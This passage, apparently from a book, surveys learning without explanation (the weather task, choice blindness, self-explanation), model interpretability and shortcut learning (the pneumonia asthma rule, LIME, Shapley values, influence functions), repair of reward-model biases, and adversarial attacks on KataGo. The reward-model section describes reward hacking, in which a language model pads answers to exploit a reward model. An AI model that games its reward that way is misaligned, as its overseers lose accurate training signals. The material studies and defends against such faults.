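Mirror drawing is a bodily skill, and learning may work differently for judgement, which the weather-prediction task tests. A participant sees one, two or three cards from a set of four, guesses whether they mean rain or sunshine, and then learns the answer. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* gives the probabilities for a typical version. One card goes with rain and another with sunshine, each 75% of the time. The other two are weaker predictors, at 57% each.

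These odds limit how well anyone can do. Someone who sees only the strong rain card and always says "rain" will be right 75% of the time. People often match the odds instead, saying "rain" about three-quarters of the time, which makes them right only (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 62.5% of the time. With a weak card, always giving the more likely answer scores 57% and matching scores 51%. Remembering that sunshine followed this card last time doesn't help much either, because next time it may not.

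Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (1994), gave three tasks of this type to amnesic patients and to people with normal memory. Both groups improved at the same rate, from 50% correct to about 65%. After about 50 trials, the people with normal memory began to do better than the patients, presumably because they could now use what they remembered.

In *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) tested amnesic patients alongside patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages a different part of the brain. The amnesic patients learned the task normally but remembered little about the training sessions, while the patients with Parkinson's remembered the sessions well but failed to learn the task. This answers the objection that the task is so easy that a damaged memory is good enough for it, and it shows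 that a good memory of one's attempts was neither necessary nor sufficient for this learning.

Other researchers dispute that the learning happens outside awareness. Lagnado, Newell and colleagues (2006), in *Insight and Strategy in Multiple-Cue Learning*, asked healthy participants during training how much they were relying on each card, and their answers were fairly accurate. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* argues that the learning isn't implicit in children either. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, compared the weather task with another sorting task that seemed to rely on implicit learning. Parkinson's patients did badly on both tasks, but healthy older adults did badly only on the weather task, which suggests that the two tasks draw on different abilities. Price concludes that the weather task depends on explicit processes. Not all amnesic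 patients learn the weather task normally. A group whose brains had been damaged by lack of oxygen did worse than healthy people from early on.

The critics are probably right about healthy adults, many of whom seem to know roughly what they are doing. But knowing that a card usually means rain doesn't explain why it rains, and there is no explanation to find because the experimenter made up the odds. Like the cyclist, even a participant who can recite the odds perfectly has good counts but no explanation of the causes.

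### Credit for the first of two choices

In the weather task, people get feedback after every guess. In *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem* (2006), Fu and Anderson studied what people do when they must make two choices before finding out whether either was good.

Participants imagined themselves in a room and picked one of two colours, say red or blue, to move to the next room. Red led to room 2 80% of the time and otherwise to room 3, and blue had the reverse probabilities. They then picked yellow or green, which led to an exit or a dead end. In room 2, yellow led to the exit 60% of the time and green 40%. In room 3, yellow led to it 20% of the time and green 40%. Each participant did this 200 times.

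Someone who remembers whole attempts should learn the first choice sooner than the second. If they pick the second colour at random, starting with red gets them out 46% of the time and starting with blue 34%, a difference they can notice. If they pick the first colour at random, yellow and green both get them out 40% of the time, so they can't tell which is better until they take the first choice into account.

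Learning by trial and error should work in the opposite order. The second choice gets credit first because the exit comes straight after it. A learner still picking at random reaches the exit half the time from room 2 but only 30% of the time from room 3, and so comes to value room 2 more. Arriving there then counts as a small success, and credit passes back to red. This works only if the learner can tell the rooms apart. If they look identical, both get the same average value of 0.4, and red and blue seem equally good.

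To test this, Fu and Anderson put a different object in each of the two rooms for half the participants, such as a computer in one and a telephone in the other. They also gave half the participants a second task, meant to stop them from memorizing their choices, in which they listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever one matched the digit two places earlier. Afterwards all 48 participants wrote down which colours they thought were better.

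| | Objects in the rooms | No objects |
|---|---|---|
| Could name all the better colours | Learned the first choice faster | Learned the first choice faster |
| Could not | Learned the second choice faster | Stayed at chance |

The results fit both predictions. People who couldn't state the full pattern still learned to choose well, as long as they could tell where they were from objects in the room. Without the objects, they had no memory or landmark to attach the credit to, and they showed no measurable learning in 200 attempts.

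Some of the people counted as "could not" had partial knowledge, though. Of the 13 people in that group who saw the objects, six could name the better colour in at least one room, and the other seven could name none. It is safer to conclude that people can learn a sequence of choices without being able to state all of it than that they can learn it while knowing nothing.

### Reasons that did not produce the choice

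People seldom say they don't know why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people gave reasons that were probably not the real ones.

In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had any effect. In another study, students memorized pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide, but they tended to explain that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

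Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this position infer a plausible reason for their choice, much as an outsider would, rather than finding the cause by introspection. Such a report is true when the plausible reason happens to be the real one, but even then it is no better informed than the outsider's guess.

Critics, including Smith and Miller (1978), replied that the experiments ask too much of the participants. The effect of position shows up only across many shoppers, and each shopper made one choice. About a quarter would have picked the rightmost pair even if position had made no difference, so even the researchers couldn't tell which shoppers it had influenced. A shopper may also have really felt that the rightmost pair was softer and chosen it for that reason. The reason would then be accurate but incomplete, because it would leave out only what made the pair feel softer.

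Choice blindness experiments avoid the first of these problems because the experimenter knows when a person is explaining a choice they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced the method in 2005. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

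*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time and had still not detected 70% by the end of the experiment. Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. One said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. Others described features of the face they had originally picked, so they may have been giving some of their true reasons. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* adds that reasons given after a swap did not differ significantly from ordinary ones in certainty, detail or emotion, so a listener could not easily have told them apart.

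Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite or embarrassed to mention it. Johansson and colleagues asked those who had reported nothing whether they would notice such a trick, and most were confident that they would. That would be an odd answer from someone who had just kept quiet about one. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* later used changes in pupil size and people's behaviour to argue that they do detect some of the swaps they don't report. If that's right, the 87% overstates how often people miss a swap. Even then, the reasons they gave would be no truer, because a person who half-noticed the swap still defended a choice they hadn't made.

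These made-up reasons may affect later decisions. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments often come to like the swapped-in option more, at least for a few seconds.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to learning than choosing stockings or faces is. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord so that it swayed, and they typically found the solution within a minute. When he asked how they had thought of the solution, most of them didn't mention the swaying cord. They said that it had just dawned on them, and one psychology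 professor described picturing monkeys swinging through trees.

H.M. did something similar when he had to sort cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner told him only whether each card was right or wrong, and changed the rule without warning. Milner and colleagues report that he changed his method correctly each time and completed all six stages, with unusually few errors from sticking to an old rule. Yet at the end he wrongly believed he had used the same principle throughout.

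### When explaining helps

Explaining may still be useful. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) recorded students talking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who later solved the most problems had made about 15 explanatory remarks per example, while the weaker students had made about three. The stronger students would work out, for instance, why a step was allowed or what condition it depended on. They also noticed more often that they had not understood something.

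That comparison can't show that explaining caused the better results, since able students may simply explain more. So Chi and colleagues ran an experiment in 1994. They asked one group of 13- and 14-year-olds to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation, while another group read the text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the group that explained and by 22 in the group that reread.

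Later studies mostly agree. A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. In mathematics, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues (2017) found small to moderate gains, including on unfamiliar types of problem, but much less evidence that the gains last.

How much a learner gains from explaining seems to depend a good deal on what it explains. Robert Siegler (1995) taught five-year-olds that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change how many there are. He told all of them whether their answers were right. Some also had to explain their own reasoning, and others had to explain how the experimenter had known the right answer. The last group learned the most, while those who explained their own reasoning learned little more than those who got only feedback.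 This result fits poorly with the view that a learner must work out why it erred before it can learn from the error, since explaining one's own reasoning resembles doing that.

Students' explanations don't have to be correct to help them learn. Chi has argued that a wrong explanation can help if the student reads on and finds that it conflicts with the text. This depends on the text being reliable.

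### When explaining gets in the way

Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo think explaining helps because it makes people look for broad patterns. In a 2010 study, they showed people eight robots of two types. Body shape predicted the type of six robots, while foot shape, which was less obvious, predicted the type of all eight. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to discover the rule about feet than people who had to describe the robots.

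If explaining works this way, it should do harm where the broad pattern is misleading. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested this by having people sort items into two categories, with feedback on each guess. In one version a simple rule fitted every item. In another it fitted most of them, and people had to learn the rest individually. Some participants had to explain why each item belonged in its category, while others only said what they were thinking. In the second version the explainers learned more slowly, because they kept looking for a rule that would cover every item and applied it to the exceptions.

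A person who only remembers which items were which avoids this problem, but can't do anything with a new item. Explaining helps when the world is regular enough for a rule to be worth finding. It usually helps in mechanics, but probably wouldn't with the weather cards.

So people can learn some things without an explanation, and can improve while believing a false one. But most of these experiments gave people dozens or hundreds of attempts with quick, accurate feedback after each, and the students had a correct text in front of them. None of the experiments covers a surgeon whose patient dies of a rare complication or an engineer whose bridge collapses. They may never see the same failure again, and the experiments give no reason to think they could learn from it the way H.M. learned to draw a star.

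## A pneumonia model and the search for wrong reasons behind right answers

MENACE's operator could see when it had lost, and CHEF's simulation showed that the broccoli had come out soggy. But a model can learn something dangerously wrong and still do well on every test its makers give it. Counting wrong answers won't reveal an error like that, so they need another way to find it before they can correct it.

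### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project decided against its most accurate models, which were neural networks.

One of the other methods produced rules a person could read. It learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average. If a hospital used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could lose the care that had lowered their risk.

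The usual test, which compares a model's predictions with what happened to patients whose records were left out of training, could not have caught this error. Those patients had been treated in the same way as the rest, so the ones with asthma did well too. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and that 20% would die at home (both figures are invented). A prediction of 5% would fit the records and one of 20% would look badly wrong, even though a hospital needs the 20% figure when deciding whether to send someone home. Correcting the error would therefore lower the test score, and more records from the same hospitals would only reinforce the 5% prediction.

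Charlie, the pricing program imagined by Pearl and Mackenzie, had the same trouble with its accurate sales records. Charlie's store could try some prices at random, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to get better data.

The neural networks had trained on similar records, so the researchers assumed that they had learned the same pattern about asthma. The researchers knew of several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they were reluctant to use the networks because they had found the problem only by happening to test a readable method as well, and they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get extra care and so appear to be at low risk.

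They chose logistic regression instead, which adds up a weighted score for each patient. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could simply change the weight for asthma. On one dataset, logistic regression was considerably less accurate than the networks, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.86 for the networks and 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived.

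### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a model of the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve learned from the data that gives the points a patient gets for one feature, such as age. The last sum covers a few pairs of features that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The model had 56 terms, each of which fits on a small graph. It scored 0.858 on the test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular method that is much harder to read, so in this case using a readable model did not reduce accuracy.

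The asthma pattern turned up again, and anyone looking at the graph could see it. An expert can edit the asthma term in one step, without changing the other terms. For example, a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If having asthma adds −0.3 (again an invented figure), the total is −2.5 and the risk is 7.6%. Setting the term to zero brings the risk back to 10%, and setting it to +0.5 raises the risk to about 15%.

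The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating before removing either term. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Normal ones had apparently all been recorded as zero.

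These graphs explain the model faithfully because they are the model itself. But they show only what it learned, and people who knew about intensive care had to explain why asthma looked protective. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs describe correlations and would change if someone added or removed a feature and retrained the model. If someone deleted the asthma column and retrained, the model might recover part of the same pattern from wheezing, which is also in the records, whereas editing the finished graph avoids this problem.

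In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and argued that it would still be unsafe to use until an expert could understand and edit it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues more generally that when a model is right for the wrong reasons, the fault is hard to see in its predictions, and the usual measures miss it when computed on data similar to the training data.

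### Explaining models that nobody can read

Networks that classify images can have millions of weights, and no one can read them one by one. Researchers have therefore developed methods for calculating an explanation from outside, after the model has made its decision. (Language models can also give reasons in words, but that raises separate problems.)

The simplest method for images is the saliency map. Backpropagation can continue past the weights to the input and give the slope ∂S/∂x, which is how much the score S for a class would change if each pixel x changed slightly. Colouring each pixel by the size of its slope produces the map.

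We can check the map on the earlier network that split its weight between two features, learning output = a + b when only a mattered. Both slopes are 1, so the map correctly shows that the network relies on b as much as on a, but it doesn't show that relying on b is a fault.

A slope also describes only tiny changes. A network may be so sure of its answer that slightly changing any one pixel makes no difference, even a pixel it relied on. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a blank image x̄, moving gradually to the real one and adding up the slopes along the way:

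(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

The result depends on what counts as blank. Another variant, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps, which makes the final map less speckled.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't need to look inside the model at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain how a model classified an email, LIME deletes random sets of words thousands of times and records the model's output for each version. It then looks for a simple weighted sum g, using only a few words, that comes closest to reproducing those outputs. In other words, it minimizes

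Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the model's output for the altered email z, and π(z) gives more weight to versions that are close to the original. The weights in g are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

This assumes that the model behaves roughly like a weighted sum for emails similar to this one, and that words or patches are the right units. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", a decision that no set of patches could explain. The sampling also adds some uncertainty, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that people should not overlook it.

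#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used them to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Here the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. The method adds the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when each one arrives, and averages this over every possible order of arrival. For feature i out of n, the value is

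φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the output when the model knows only the features in S.

Suppose a model gives an average patient a 10% risk of death. If it knows only that the patient is old, it says 20%. If it knows only that the patient has asthma, it says 8%, and if it knows both, it says 12%. There are two possible orders:

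| Order of arrival | Change due to age | Change due to asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then asthma | +10 | −8 |
| Asthma, then age | +4 | −2 |
| Average | +7 | −5 |

The two values add up to +2, the difference between this patient's 12% and the average of 10%. A doctor who saw −5 next to asthma would have good reason to be suspicious.

v(S) is hard to calculate because most models can't run with features missing. The usual solution is to fill in the missing features with values from other patients, but this can create implausible patients, such as someone with no history of asthma who wheezes constantly. Exact calculation is also impractical for large models. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion sets, so programs such as SHAP approximate the Shapley values.

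#### Influence functions

Influence functions trace a decision back to the training data. They estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing, which is a counterfactual that anyone could check by retraining the model without it. Retraining once for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics. Removing training example z from n examples changes the loss on a test case by about

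(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The two ∇L terms are the gradients of the loss on the test case and on the training example. H is a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. A training example has a lot of influence if it and the test case affect the same weights and the other examples do little to constrain those weights.

The approximation is easy to check on a model that predicts the average of its data. With data of 1, 2 and 9, the prediction is 4. The method estimates that removing the 9 would shift the prediction by (4 − 9)/3 = −1.67. The prediction actually falls to 1.5, a shift of −2.5. The estimate is poor because one example in three is a large share of the data. With 100 examples, it would be within 1% of the true shift.

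The mathematics assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally break these assumptions. When Koh and Liang checked the estimates by retraining a network of 2,616 weights, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. That is encouraging, but current models are many thousands of times larger.

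Koh and Liang also used the method to trace a fault they had planted. They had records of 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital within a month. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the four remaining children were ones who had. The model then wrongly predicted that many other children would return. Its weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang measured how much each training example had influenced one of the wrong predictions, the four children were 30 to 40 times more influential than any other patient. However, this fault produced wrong answers on the test, so they had an error to start from.

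*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text. In this paper, a positive score for a training example means that the model would be less confident in its answer if it had been trained without that example.

### Do these explanations reveal faults?

The first results were promising. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. The researchers also removed many such words by hand, trained a second version, and tested both on new web pages about the same two subjects.

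| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations of two classifiers' decisions to people recruited online who knew nothing about machine learning. Most of them picked the better classifier, even though the worse one scored higher on the usual test.

In another study, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But the study had no control group that looked at the pictures again without explanations, and nearly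 half the students had already thought of snow. The study shows that an explanation can confirm a suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that explanations reveal faults people haven't thought of.

#### Random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the more basic question of whether an explanation depends on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of that learning should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and compared their saliency maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

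Plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes as it works backward through the network, barely changed when the weights were randomized. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the signs of the values were scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some of these maps. People may find a map convincing simply because it traces the object they can see.

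The test has its own weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one determined the label. The paper also notes that the correct map is generally unknown.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier, finds large changes in the maps, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because the test can show only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still leave out the feature that decided the answer.

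#### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults to see which ones explanations could reveal. In one test, they trained a classifier on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier could then tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. All 15 explanation methods they tried produced maps that emphasized the background. The maps' visual similarity to a reference map of the background ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

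The methods did much worse at detecting wrong labels. The researchers mislabeled 10% of the training images, then compared the maps for these images with maps from a model trained on the right labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the wrong labels.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. Depending on the type of map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second classifier's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the other faulty classifiers more firmly, mainly because of their wrong answers, which people could see without a map.

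#### Faults that nobody suspects

In these tests, the researchers knew what they had planted and where to look for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know this. They planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes, and a slight background blur. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images switched the model's answer to the one paired with that shortcut more than 85% of the time.

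When an X-ray had the tag, the maps usually highlighted it. But a user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where the maps can't highlight it. The methods failed with the blur even when the researchers tested for it directly. The maps also sometimes highlighted the tag for a model that didn't use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and some saw the most influential training images. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user has to name, such as stripes. A control group saw only the predictions.

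| Median rating (5 = definitely recommend) | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The explanations did make people more cautious about the faulty model, which they rated 3 instead of 4, but the only group that rejected it had both a warning and TCAV. The pneumonia researchers had an advantage over most of these participants because their readable model listed every feature it used, and they knew enough medicine to see that one feature was wrong. A map shows one decision at a time, and the user has to choose which decisions to look at.

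### Repairing a shortcut with and without an explanation

Once people have found a shortcut, an explanation can help them remove it. Ribeiro and colleagues had people recruited online mark words in LIME's explanations of the newsgroup classifier that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice with new people. Each person took under four minutes a round. The classifiers became more accurate on the new web pages, which none of the participants had seen.

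A more direct approach is to build the correction into training. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez penalize a network for relying on features that a person has marked as irrelevant. The network minimizes

ordinary loss + λ × Σ (mark × slope)²,

where the mark is 1 for an irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise, the slope is the one used in a saliency map, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This would repair the network that learned output = a + b. With b marked, the penalty is λ × wb², so the total is lowest when wb is 0 and wa is 2. The network then gives the right answer even when b is missing, although no training example has ever shown that case.

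Laura Rieger and colleagues tested this method in 2020 on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got about 60% of the test images right, and the penalized network got 99%. In another version, the colour of the digit indicated the answer in training, and the colours were reversed in the test. Both networks then got almost every answer wrong. The penalty applies to individual pixels, so researchers can use it to discourage a network from relying on a corner of the image, but not from relying on colour.

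Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues published in 2021, doesn't use explanations of the model's decisions. It trains a model briefly, identifies the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with much more weight on those examples. The idea is that the first model will learn the easy shortcut, so its mistakes will mostly be cases where the shortcut fails.

In Waterbirds, one of its benchmarks, a model has to tell waterbirds from land birds. In the training data, 1,057 waterbirds appear against water and only 56 against land, while 3,498 land birds appear against land and 184 against water. Suppose the first model relies on the background and gets all 240 exceptions wrong. If each exception then counts 20 times in training the second model, the data has the equivalent of 1,120 waterbirds on land and 3,680 land birds on water, which makes the background almost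 useless for telling the two kinds of bird apart.

In CelebA, the other benchmark in the table below, the model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair. The shortcut is gender, since few of the blond people in the data are men. "Worst group" means accuracy on whichever combination the model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. The last row is group DRO, a method that uses the group label of every training example and gives the most weight to whichever group the model is doing worst on.

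| Accuracy (average / worst group) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% / 72.6% | 95.6% / 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% / 86.7% | 88.0% / 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% |

Just Train Twice achieves most of what group DRO does without anyone identifying the shortcut in the training data. It still relies on some outside knowledge, because Liu and colleagues used a smaller set of examples labelled by group to decide how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give its mistakes. Choosing these settings by average accuracy would be risky, since ordinary training looks best by that measure.

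The method also needs training examples that don't fit what the first model learned. The network that learned output = a + b made no mistakes in training, so a second round would have nothing to correct. The pneumonia data are a harder case. They include asthma patients who died, and the method could give them more weight, but it would also give more weight to other patients whose deaths the first model failed to predict. Asthma would probably still look protective, because the records show fewer deaths among patients who had it. Penalizing reliance on asthma would work, but only after someone had realized that the pattern was misleading.

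### Checking an explanation by rewriting the answer

Recent work has applied these ideas to reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, the language model will learn to pad its answers.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. Each explanation names a specific habit, such as "restates the question first". To test the explanation, another language model adds the habit to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. The paper then uses the results to train the explainer further, rewarding explanations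 that passed both checks over ones that didn't.

In one example, the task was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. One answer worked step by step to v = 24, and the reward model gave it 4.8. The other just stated v = 4 and got 2.4. Both are wrong, since v is −1. The explainer suggested that the reward model favored step-by-step working. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6, well below the short answer's original score. So the explanation was faithful, and it exposed a fault in the reward model, which was rewarding the appearance of careful work.

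Most explanations failed at least one check. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both checks, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. About a quarter would have passed if the rewrites had moved the scores up or down at random. Some failures may be due to poor rewrites, although two language models, one of them the rewriter itself, rated the quality of the edits at over 9 out of 10 on average.

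He and colleagues then used the explanations to repair the reward model. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six habits that seemed to raise scores without improving the answers, including padding, a polished style and repeating details from the question. They took pairs in which people had preferred one answer, added one of these habits to the other answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the first. For comparison, they trained a copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. They used two benchmarks to measure how well each version resisted superficial tricks and biases.

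| Score on RewardHackBench / JudgeBiasBench | Before | After ordinary data | After corrective data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 62.6 | 74.8 / 65.1 | 77.8 / 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 69.0 | 76.2 / 70.1 | 78.7 / 74.5 |
| Skywork | 76.9 / 75.8 | 77.6 / 76.4 | 78.0 / 76.6 |

The corrective data helped more than ordinary data every time, and scores on a test of general judgement changed by no more than two points. But on RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the gain. The explanations made a bigger difference on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary data produced about a third of the gain for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral. Skywork, which started out strongest, hardly improved on either benchmark.

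The rewriting check can show that a reward model gives higher scores for a habit, but not that the habit is bad. He and colleagues used a language model to help filter out habits that reflected real quality, much as doctors had to decide which of the pneumonia model's graphs were wrong. Their comparison also doesn't show how much the explainer contributed. Researchers already knew that reward models tend to give higher scores for length and polish, so corrective data built from a list of known biases might have worked about as well.

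## A Go program that kept losing to variants of one attack

He and colleagues tested their repaired reward models on fixed benchmarks. A repair faces a harder test when an opponent can study the repaired system and look for new ways to make it fail. Researchers have run that kind of test several times on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human but kept making a blunder that amateurs avoid.

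### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the skill lies in judging which groups will survive, often long before any are captured.

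KataGo, created by David Wu, combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves are promising in a position and how likely each player is to win. The search tries those moves and the likely replies, and uses the network to assess the resulting positions. Researchers measure the search's depth in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo learns by playing itself. Training adjusts the network to bring its suggested moves closer to the ones the search preferred, and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual results.

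The program is extremely strong. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap.

MENACE had only one result per game to spread over all its moves. KataGo gets feedback on every move it searches, because the search can show that a move turns out worse than the network estimated. The search also compares what would follow from different moves, which is a kind of counterfactual. But it uses the network to evaluate the position at the end of each line of play. If the network is wrong about a whole type of group, the search can repeat the error in thousands of positions.

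### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary network purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights.

The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. They then trained the adversary again, and it learned a different attack.

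*Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the new attack unfolds. The adversary builds a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's stones, which by now form a closed loop, or cyclic group. KataGo has many chances to save the loop, but its estimate of its own position stays high and it doesn't take them. Eventually the adversary captures the whole loop.

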